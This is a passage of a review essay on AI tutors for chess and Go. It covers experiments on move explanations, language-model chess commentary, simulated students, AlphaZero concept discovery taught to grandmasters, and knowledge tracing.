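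One group got only the recommendation. A second also got an empty, or "placebic", explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations and showed everyone in a group the same ones, so the experiment did not use a model of the student.

They scored each solved puzzle as

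score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so mistakes and slow play both lowered the score. The last column converts the test score into the time it would take to solve a two-move puzzle without error.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score | Equivalent test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

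During practice, the group given empty explanations did best, significantly better than the group given none. On the test it did worst, significantly worse than the group given actionable explanations. The difference between actionable explanations and none was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that a good explanation is better than just seeing the right move.

After the test, the three groups were about equally satisfied with the practice and the program, and they rated its explanations about equally. The people who had learned more from their explanations apparently did not notice that they had. A tutor that chose explanations by student ratings would therefore have had little reason to prefer the actionable ones.

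The result calls for some caution. The researchers excluded puzzles that people did not finish, spent more than five minutes on or got wrong more than ten times. This removed 163 of the 371 test attempts and left 70 people. If one kind of explanation led more people to give up, the scores would not show it. The test also came right after the practice, so it did not measure what people remembered later.

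### Choosing between true explanations

Several explanations of the same mistake can all be true, and some will help a particular student more than others. Suppose she has left her knight where her opponent can take it. She saves the knight in 35% of new positions of this kind, and a tutor predicts how three remarks would change that:

| Remark | Right move if she tries the same position again | Right move in new positions |
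|---|---|---|
| "You should have moved the knight to d3" | 95% | 36% |
| "Two pieces attacked your knight and only one defended it" | 85% | 45% |
| "After each of your opponent's moves, check what it attacks" | 60% | 55% |

The first remark gives away the answer, so it looks best if the tutor only shows her the same position again. The third helps her most in later games. The second might work better for another student who always checks for threats but miscounts the defenders.

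In general, the tutor should choose the explanation e with the highest value of

V(e) = average over new positions s of Σ p(a | s, e) Q(s, a)

where p(a | s, e) is the chance that she plays move a in position s after hearing the explanation, Q(s, a) is her expected score after that move, and the sum runs over all her legal moves. Without e, p would be an ordinary human-play policy.

Maia cannot estimate p(a | s, e) because it cannot take an explanation, e, as input. Siu and Istead's UniMaia accepts text, but nothing in its training would teach it how a lesson changes someone's play. To learn p(a | s, e), a model would need records of many players who heard different explanations and then faced new positions. Shymanski and colleagues collected roughly this kind of data from 70 people, covering two tactics.

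Researchers outside chess have built programs that choose explanations this way without such data. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a running estimate of its listener, including the listener's expertise and attentiveness. The agent uses this estimate to choose whether to repeat a point, add information, give an example or draw a comparison, preferring the simplest option that should improve understanding. It was tested on simulated listeners, so the results show that it adapts to different listeners, but not that people would understand more.

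### Language models that explain chess moves

A tutor also needs true explanations to choose from, and language models have often produced false ones. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had six language models explain moves in 325 positions as if teaching an intermediate player. They chose 200 of the positions because Maia-2 predicted a mistake there, but the language models wrote their explanations without Maia-2.

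The researchers split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4". A language model acting as judge then checked the claims using Stockfish and programs that can list every piece a queen attacks. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its claims wrong when it worked without such tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.8% wrong. With the tools, the error rates fell to 9.2% and 7.5%. The real rates were probably higher, because strong players reviewed a sample and found errors in many claims that the judge had accepted. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

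The tools made a bigger difference to how well the models recognised bad moves. Of 265 moves, 41 were clear mistakes. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, only five of which were among the mistakes. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 mistakes.

Access to an engine helped less with deciding what to say. The best model mentioned 61% of the ideas that expert commentators considered important, and GPT-5.4 mentioned about 44% with or without tools. The experts' list is the same for every reader, so covering all of it might overwhelm a beginner.

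Other researchers have connected a language model directly to a chess network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* introduces QUEEN, which lets a small language model read the internal activity of a Leela network while it writes. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. They then improved the explanations in rounds:

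1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that follows each of those moves.
3. A second language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
4. The researchers discard the new explanation if Stockfish finds that its line contains a worse or illegal move where it departs from the old one.
5. They train QUEEN on the explanations that remain.

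Seven rounds raised its playing strength from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. It predicted a line of play without mistakes in 69% of tactical puzzles, compared with 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

QUEEN's descriptions of chess ideas were weaker. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of concepts such as forks and pins, and gave its own descriptions 3.61. A model may favour its own writing, but the researchers accept that QUEEN sometimes describes motifs that aren't there. They did not test the explanations on players. They also did not model the reader, so QUEEN would presumably explain a position the same way to a beginner and a master.

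*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) presents a third system, LLAMIA, which also combines a language model with a chess model and takes some account of the player. One of its tasks is to infer a player's intention behind a move from her earlier moves, rating and remaining time. A tutor could use this to respond to her reasoning. If she left a knight undefended because she was planning an attack, "your attack is one move too slow" may help her more than a reminder that the knight was in danger. But the tutor couldn't predict from her intention alone how she would respond to the explanation.

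### A simulated student that reads advice

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to predicting the effect of an explanation. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate individual players and to change its move in response to a coach's advice. For each position, the model receives a summary of the player's past games and the five most likely moves according to Maia-2. The researchers first trained it on 100,000 records from 100 Lichess players, then trained a separate copy for each of 30 players on 1,000 of that player's records.

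A fifth of the training examples included advice. In these, the player had made a move that was not the engine's first choice. A larger language model with access to the best move then wrote advice in one of four styles: correcting the error directly, comparing several moves, describing a plan or only asking questions. The simulated student had to answer with the best move.

The table shows how often each model predicted the player's own move, and how often it switched to the engine's move after reading advice.

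| Model | Player's own move | Engine's move after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the student | 23.2% | 71.9% |
| StudentSim | 51.5% | 90.7% |

The first column shows that StudentSim imitates players fairly well, though it had help from Maia-2's suggestions, which GPT-5.4 did not get. The second column is much weaker evidence that StudentSim responds to advice as those players would. Nobody gave the advice to the 30 players, so there is no record of how they respond to it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest controlled studies with real students.

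Every example with advice in StudentSim's training data ended in the engine's move, so the model learned that advice always works. It succeeded 99.6% of the time after direct corrections and 76.5% after questions alone, but the difference may only reflect how much of the answer each style gives away. In one test, raising the share of training examples with advice from zero to 2.5% increased the success rate from 17% to 83%. The model had probably learned to follow hints in general, which real students may not do.

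One of the paper's examples shows another problem with using the engine's move as the target. White has a queen, a bishop and a pawn against a bare king, and the player pushed the pawn instead of giving check with the queen. The researchers call this a serious blunder because the centipawn evaluation dropped sharply, but White wins easily after either move. A good tutor would probably not correct the pawn push and would spend the lesson on something else.

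Yang and colleagues then used the simulated student to train a tutor. The tutor wrote advice about a position in which a real player had made a mistake, and the simulated student then chose a new move. The tutor earned a reward if Stockfish rated that move higher than the original one. The reward also depended on whether the advice followed the intended teaching style and described the board correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student and kept a third without this extra training. Eight competitive players rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

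| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on every measure, but only its reward included the checks on style and accuracy. Those checks could account for most of its lead in personalisation and avoiding errors. Its lead in guidance quality, which the checks target less directly, was much smaller. "Personalisation" meant suiting a student who likes learning through questions, and the training used the version of StudentSim that imitates players in general, so the tutor did not learn to adapt to individuals.

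The raters judged the advice without learning from it themselves, and Shymanski and colleagues' study showed that people's opinions of an explanation may reveal little about its effect. The reward has a similar weakness because it depends on a second attempt at the same position. The tutor can earn it most reliably by giving away the move, and only the check on teaching style discourages this. Testing the simulated student on new positions would reward the tutor for explaining the idea behind the move, but only if the simulation had first learned from real students how much of an explanation they can apply to new positions.

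## What people have learned from machines that do not model them

StudentSim's tutor tested its advice on a simulated student. Chess and Go players, however, have learned for decades from programs built only to play well. The players' results are the best available evidence of how much a strong domain model can teach without a student model.

The most ambitious attempt came from Google DeepMind, where Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They described the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and a journal published it as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

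### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

Researchers looking for concepts inside a network often begin with a list of human ones, as Jiao and colleagues did with their linear probes of Maia-2. Such a list can't include an idea that nobody has had. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choice of moves instead. They represented a concept as a list of numbers that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity, and looked for patterns that could explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another.

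Suppose AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and a line that it rejects. If z_t⁺ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ its state after t moves of the rejected one, the researchers find v by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

The conditions require the pattern to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring their signs. Minimising it sets most of them to zero, so the concept involves as little of the network as possible. (As printed, a v made entirely of zeros would meet every condition, so a working version has to demand some minimum difference.)

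Here is a toy example in which the internal state has only three numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Only the first number is higher in the preferred line both times. If the pattern must be stronger by at least 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two numbers no weight.

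One of the layers the researchers studied has 16,384 numbers, so a single pair of lines is consistent with many patterns. They narrowed these down by adding rejected lines that branch off later, each with its own conditions. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the conditions.

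The researchers drew their starting positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were only 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the weaker, so the disagreements point to ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

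### The teachability test

Many of the patterns apply to just one position or match something players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. The test has four steps:

1. Find other positions that satisfy the conditions for v. These are the concept's prototypes, and AlphaZero's preferred line is the solution to each.
2. Choose a student from AlphaZero's training checkpoints, the copies saved as it learned. The student is the latest checkpoint whose first-choice move matches the finished program's in under 20% of the prototypes.
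3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to bring its policy closer to the teacher's, using the KL divergence between the two as the loss.
4. Measure how often student and teacher choose the same move in the remaining prototypes.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help. The students learned to solve a concept's positions faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play training.

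Training on the prototypes also improved the students' play in random positions more than training on random positions did. Part of the gain was therefore probably general improvement, which the test doesn't completely separate from learning the concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper reports this figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, so many concepts may have been dropped because every available checkpoint already agreed with the teacher too often, rather than because a student failed to learn them in training.

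### The novelty filter

The researchers then checked whether each remaining concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions its internal states covered. In the last layer of the main network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In a later layer that feeds the policy, they covered 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board inputs covered almost the same number for both (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's higher counts were not simply the result of more varied positions.

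For an individual concept, the novelty score is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

where the uᵢ are k directions from the grandmasters' games, the wᵢ are k directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that reconstruct v best. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the score is 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

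A positive score doesn't prove that no person knows the idea. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky when they are short of time. Schut and colleagues also accept that a new concept may combine familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term pressure, in positions where people would not think to use them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and each held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters got no explanations in words and did not know which puzzles shared a concept.

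| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour matters, although it looks pointless, because in the main line White soon gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing without that pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. He called a related idea useful but "not natural".

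The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it is probably not just luck, but it is much less certain than it would be with the published error.

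The study also had no control group, although the researchers had compared the AI students with others trained on random positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may have learned that the answers tended to be surprising and started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players search for non-obvious ideas anyway.

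Even with four participants, the researchers could have included a control by testing each grandmaster on four concepts but showing AlphaZero's lines for only two. Scores would have risen mainly on those two if the grandmasters had learned the concepts, and on all four if they had become more willing to look for strange moves in general.

Schut and colleagues chose elite players because an idea that a world champion misses may well be new to human chess. A club player would miss many of the same moves for ordinary reasons, such as miscalculating a capture. Elite players could also work out an idea from a few lines of moves, without a verbal explanation. The researchers expect that other players might need a different kind of teaching, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

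### Why the AI student may pick the wrong lessons

All 13 concepts had passed the teachability test, yet the grandmasters failed to improve on five of them. They had only four puzzles per concept before and after the teaching, so some of these failures could be due to chance. The grandmasters saw none of the rejected concepts, so nobody knows how many of those they could have learned. Schut and colleagues cautioned in the 2023 version that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people.

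The test can go wrong in both directions, as these invented figures show:

| Concept | Early AlphaZero's agreement with the teacher | Grandmasters' success before and after a lesson | Teachability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on many small details of the position | 15%, rising to 70% | 25%, then 25% | Pass |
| AlphaZero picks it up very early | 45% at the earliest checkpoint | 20%, then 60% | Fail |
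| Builds on endgame knowledge | 10%, rising to 12% | 30%, then 70% | Fail |

The first concept passes because the student has the same design as the teacher and shares part of its training. The student can probably represent the pattern easily, and training can adjust the whole network slightly on each of 50 passes. It can learn from the examples without an explicit description of what they have in common, whereas a grandmaster has to work that out from four solved puzzles and then recognise it in a new position.

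The second concept fails because even the earliest checkpoint agrees with the teacher too often to serve as the student. A program that teaches itself does not necessarily learn things in the order people do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, describes how AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, rediscovered people's standard corner patterns during 40 days of training and then dropped some in favour of its own. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg likewise found that partly trained versions of Leela were poor models of human players at every level.

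The third concept fails because the checkpoint lacks the prerequisite knowledge. A grandmaster already has that knowledge and can learn the concept quickly.

A human-play model would better identify what the student doesn't yet know. A tutor could set Maia-3 to the student's rating and keep the concepts for which it predicts AlphaZero's move in under 20% of the prototypes. This would restore the second concept and could select different lessons for different players. But training Maia-3 on the prototypes would still adjust a network's weights, so the first concept might pass that test too.

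The tutor could instead choose concepts the way it chose the knight fork, by comparing the model's predictions at two ratings. But this would exclude any idea that no human group uses, and Schut and colleagues were looking for such ideas. The method would be better suited to a club player who wants to learn what experts know than to a world champion who wants to learn what only AlphaZero knows.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

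Professional Go players have learned from engines on a far larger scale, and have chosen for themselves what to learn. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, broke a rule that players learn as children about how far from the edge to make that kind of attack. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. The program used its estimates of human play to choose moves, not to teach anyone.

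The machines were far stronger than the people who learned from them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would expect to score about six points in 10,000 games against AlphaGo Zero.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, which analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the engine's choice.

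For each game, the researchers also recorded the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After AlphaGo, these novel moves came earlier and were better. On the study's index of decision quality, they improved by 1.11 points, while other moves improved by 0.60. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

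Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the engines' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent departed from the engine's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Memorisation may still explain part of the improvement, especially in the opening.

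A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show that engines caused the change, but the review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new engines and did not improve significantly, while players with access improved. The review also reports that the improvement began after a free engine came out in early 2017, not immediately after AlphaGo's victory. The improvement reached about two percentage points per move in under two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

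The delay suggests that watching a superhuman program play is less useful than querying it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise found that seeing an AI's reasoning processes seemed to improve professionals' decisions. A player with her own engine can try the move she would have played and see the engine's reply. Schut and colleagues suggest adding such interaction to future versions of their experiment.

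Unlike the Go professionals, the chess-club players in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment learned less when they could press a button during training to see the engine's best move. Go professionals can't consult an engine in a tournament, so they have strong reasons to work out why its moves are good, and they know enough to do so. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner would gain from the same engine.

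### Playing more complicated games

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks for a change in playing style by measuring "strategic tension", which is high when many unsettled areas of the board depend on one another.

For each position, they built a network of stone groups and contested areas. They added random stones, used KataGo to see which areas changed owner together, and gave those areas stronger links. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many areas are connected at once. Four areas joined in two separate pairs, with links of strength 1, have a tension of 1. If all four are linked to one another, the tension is 3, and a single move can affect the whole board.

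The researchers applied this measure to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. In recent years, professionals' games have had nearly as much tension as those of Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero.

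Among amateurs, tension falls as skill rises, so players getting better in general would not explain this increase. Beginners create tension by starting many small fights next to one another. The researchers found that the tension in professionals' games comes from coordination across the board, although these games also have more captures than they used to.

The evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim that AI taught them to do this. The study has no comparison group, and the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. The study also measures style, so it can't show who became a better player. In balanced positions, people's error rates still rise through the middlegame as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

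### Chess computers as sparring partners

Players can also learn from a machine by playing against it. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied what happened when home chess computers went on sale. Their working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000, but their project page lists over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

The study compared players in countries that chess computers reached at different times. Western Europeans could buy the computers from 1977, but they became common in the Soviet Union and its successor states only after 1989. If Western players had gained 30 rating points and Soviet players 10 over the same period, for example, the estimated effect of the computers would be 20 points. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the computers.

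Western players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and players in the former Soviet Union partly caught up after 1989. A technical limitation made early chess computers more useful opponents for someone playing White. Players with access to them improved more with White than with Black, which makes it more likely that computers were responsible.

Only players who were weaker than the computers available at the time benefited. The first chess computers played like amateurs at best, so strong players did not benefit until better ones came out. Players with few chess events nearby gained more than those with plenty of human opponents, and the gap between strong and weak players narrowed. People with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, apparently because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

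However, players with access to computers for training became less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the computers' consistency, since a machine doesn't lose concentration as a tired person does. This is some of the most direct evidence that a learner can miss something by training only with a program that doesn't play like a person.

A Maia bot that sampled its moves could give a learner practice at punishing human mistakes. But the chess-computer study also suggests that a useful opponent should be stronger than the learner, so a bot set to her own rating would be too weak. Setting it a few hundred points higher might be a reasonable compromise, because it would challenge her and still make human mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka's data end two decades before Maia, so we can't tell from them whether this would work better than practising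 against an ordinary engine.

### Passing on a machine's discovery

Most chess players will never study AlphaZero's network, but they might learn one of its ideas from somebody who has. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strategy discovered by a machine would last as people passed it on to one another. They recruited 1,155 people to play a simple game with a counterintuitive solution.

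In the game, a player makes ten moves through a network of nodes, and each move gains or loses points. The best strategy is to accept early losses to reach a part of the network where each move can earn 400 points, but most people avoid losses. A learning program found this strategy in five minutes by training on 1,000 networks, while people got through only six in the same time.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and everyone else was human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves, then solved the network themselves with feedback. People knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

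| | Populations with machines at the start | Human-only populations |
|---|---|---|
| Used the best strategy in every later generation | 9 | 0 |
| Used it for a time | 6 | 1 |
| Never found it | 0 | 14 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the other populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and by the last generation everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine. People in these populations scored about 405 points more than those in the human-only populations in the second generation and 229 points more in the fifth, when no machine had played for four generations.

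Every network was new, so people could not have relied on a memorised sequence. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so the strategy spread only through demonstrations. The grandmasters likewise had only AlphaZero's lines to learn from.

None of the machines had a model of its students. People chose what to learn by comparing scores and copying whoever did best. Brinkmann and colleagues found in a simulation that when simulated people instead copied a random member of the previous generation, adding machines no longer helped them keep a strategy that was hard to discover.

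Choosing lessons this way is much harder in chess. Scores in the experiment differed by hundreds of points, whereas a single new idea changes a chess player's results too little to notice over a few games. The experiment's strategy was also simple enough to state in a sentence, but Schut and colleagues, who had AlphaZero's solutions and internal states, warned that their descriptions might not fully capture its concepts. In the simulation, machines brought a lasting benefit only when their strategy was hard for people to discover and at most moderately hard to pass on.

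## Whether modelling the student matters as much as modelling the domain

Go professionals improved with engines that had no information about them, so not everybody needs a tutor that models the student. A student model also can't teach alone, because a tutor that predicted a player's every mistake would still need an engine to establish that each one was a mistake. It is harder to say how much more people would learn if a tutor that already had a strong engine also modelled them. That depends on what the student model is supposed to predict.

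### Three things called a student model

Researchers use the term for models that estimate quite different things:

| What the model estimates | Example | How to check it | Do Maia-type models supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 35% of players rated 1200 find this fork | Compare the figure with real games | Yes |
| Present knowledge | She understands forks | Test her on new positions | Only indirectly |
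| The effect of teaching | Ten puzzles would help her more than an explanation | Teach randomly chosen students and test them later | No |

A model can predict moves accurately without showing what each player knows. Suppose 35% of players rated 1200 find a fork. Each of them might have about a one-in-three chance of spotting it, or a fifth of them might understand forks and nearly always find them while the rest mostly guess. Maia would give the same 35% in both cases, but the lessons should differ. In the first case everyone needs practice, while in the second most players need to learn what a fork is and the others can skip the lesson.

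Looking inside the network doesn't settle the matter, because Maia-2 holds the same simple facts about threats at every rating.

Burton and Brown (1979), in *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities*, distinguished two problems for a coaching program: inferring a player's weaknesses from her behaviour, and saying the right thing at the right time.

### Knowledge tracing

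The classic way to estimate what a student knows is knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out as a model of how people acquire skills. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching slides, calls it still the most widely used method of its kind at scale. The tutor divides the subject into separate skills and keeps a running probability, L, that the student has learned each one. Three other numbers describe the skill:

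- T is the chance that she learns it at any one opportunity to use it.
- G is the chance that she guesses correctly without knowing it.
- S is the chance that she slips, making an error although she knows it.

The predicted chance of a correct answer is

P = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

After each answer, the tutor updates L in two stages. It first uses Bayes' rule to revise L in the light of the answer:

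L′ = L(1 − S) / P if she was right, or L′ = LS / (1 − P) if she was wrong

It then allows for the chance that she has just learned the skill:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose a chess tutor starts with L = 0.40 for a student's knowledge of knight forks, with T = 0.15, G = 0.20 and S = 0.10. The predicted chance that she solves the next fork puzzle is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48. If she solves it, L′ is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the new L is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. If she fails, L drops to about 0.22. A second success in a row would raise L from 0.79 to just over 0.95, the level at which Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor treated a rule as mastered.

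A human-play model could supply the starting value. With the same rates of guessing and slipping, a 35% success rate at her rating implies that about 21% of those players know the skill ((0.35 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.21). The tutor would start at 21% and adjust the estimate as she solved puzzles. The guessing and slipping rates would have to come from players who had each tried many forks, because they can't be calculated from the overall success rate.

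Knowledge tracing fits chess less well than it fits programming. Its basic form assumes that skills are independent and that students never forget them. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) points out that one skill can be a prerequisite for another and that students forget some skills faster than others. A single chess move can also draw on several skills. A player who misses a fork may understand forks but not have noticed that her knight was free to move.

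T is a very crude forecast of the effect of teaching, because it is the same for every student and stays the same whether the tutor explains the fork, asks about it or says nothing. Knowledge tracing can therefore help a tutor decide when to stop teaching forks, but not which explanation to give.

Even for that purpose, average figures cause problems. *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994) reports on a student model in a tutor for the programming language Lisp. When students completed a fixed set of exercises, the model's predictions correlated with their later test scores at 0.69. When they instead worked until the tutor judged that they had mastered every rule, the predictions no longer distinguished strong students from weak ones. A simple count of errors still did, as students who had made more errors scored lower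 on the test, with a correlation of −0.64.

The researchers traced this to the model using the same learning rates for every student. It underestimated quick learners and gave them unnecessary practice, while it overestimated slow learners and let them stop too soon. A chess tutor that relied on the average player at each rating could make the same mistake, giving too little practice to the students who most need help.

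### Why a tutor might need to know its student

A true explanation can fail because the student doesn't know an idea it depends on. "The bishop can't take because it is pinned" doesn't help a student who hasn't learned what a pin is. If an explanation relies on five ideas and a student has an independent 90% chance of knowing each one, the chance that she knows all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A tutor with no student model could explain all five every time, but that would waste the time of students who already knew them.

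Psychologists use the term expertise reversal for cases where help that benefits novices stops helping, or even does harm, as learners gain experience. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012), a review, reports that more experienced trainees may learn less than expected from instruction that is otherwise very effective. A recent meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod drew on 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*.

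A beginner might benefit from being led through a chess ending move by move, while a stronger player would have to reconcile each hint with a method she already uses. But this effect, called expertise reversal, is only a reason to know roughly how experienced a student is, and a rating may be enough for that.

Schoolteachers provide the closest human comparison between knowing a subject and knowing its students. In *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning*, Philip Sadler and colleagues followed 181 middle-school science teachers and their 9,556 students through a school year. Teachers and students took the same multiple-choice test, and the teachers also predicted which wrong answer students would choose most often. According to Education Week's *Report Roundup* (2013), the researchers wrote 12 of the 20 questions to include a wrong answer that matched a common misconception.

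On those 12 questions, classes gained much more if their teacher could identify the popular wrong answer than if the teacher knew only the right one. On the other questions, the teacher's subject knowledge alone accounted for the larger gains, according to *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT. Among 79 US biology teachers and their 2,749 students, a teacher's knowledge of the common wrong answer also predicted better student results than knowledge of the right one.

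This is encouraging for Maia-type models, because they are good at predicting the most common wrong answer. The evidence is correlational, though, and teachers who can predict mistakes may also be more experienced or listen more closely to their students. These teachers also predicted what a typical student would answer, so their success supports modelling a typical player at each level rather than each individual.

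### Why a tutor might manage without a full model

A capable learner can do much of the work of adapting the teaching to what she knows. A Go professional doesn't need a student model to find gaps in her knowledge, because she can look for them by questioning an engine, but a beginner may not know what to ask.

In 1990, the education researcher John Self argued that tutoring programs could bypass the "intractable problem" of modelling students. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) summarises his view that designers can't build a complete and correct student model, but can build a useful one if they put usefulness ahead of completeness. He also held that the program should avoid guessing and should not diagnose problems it can't help the student fix.

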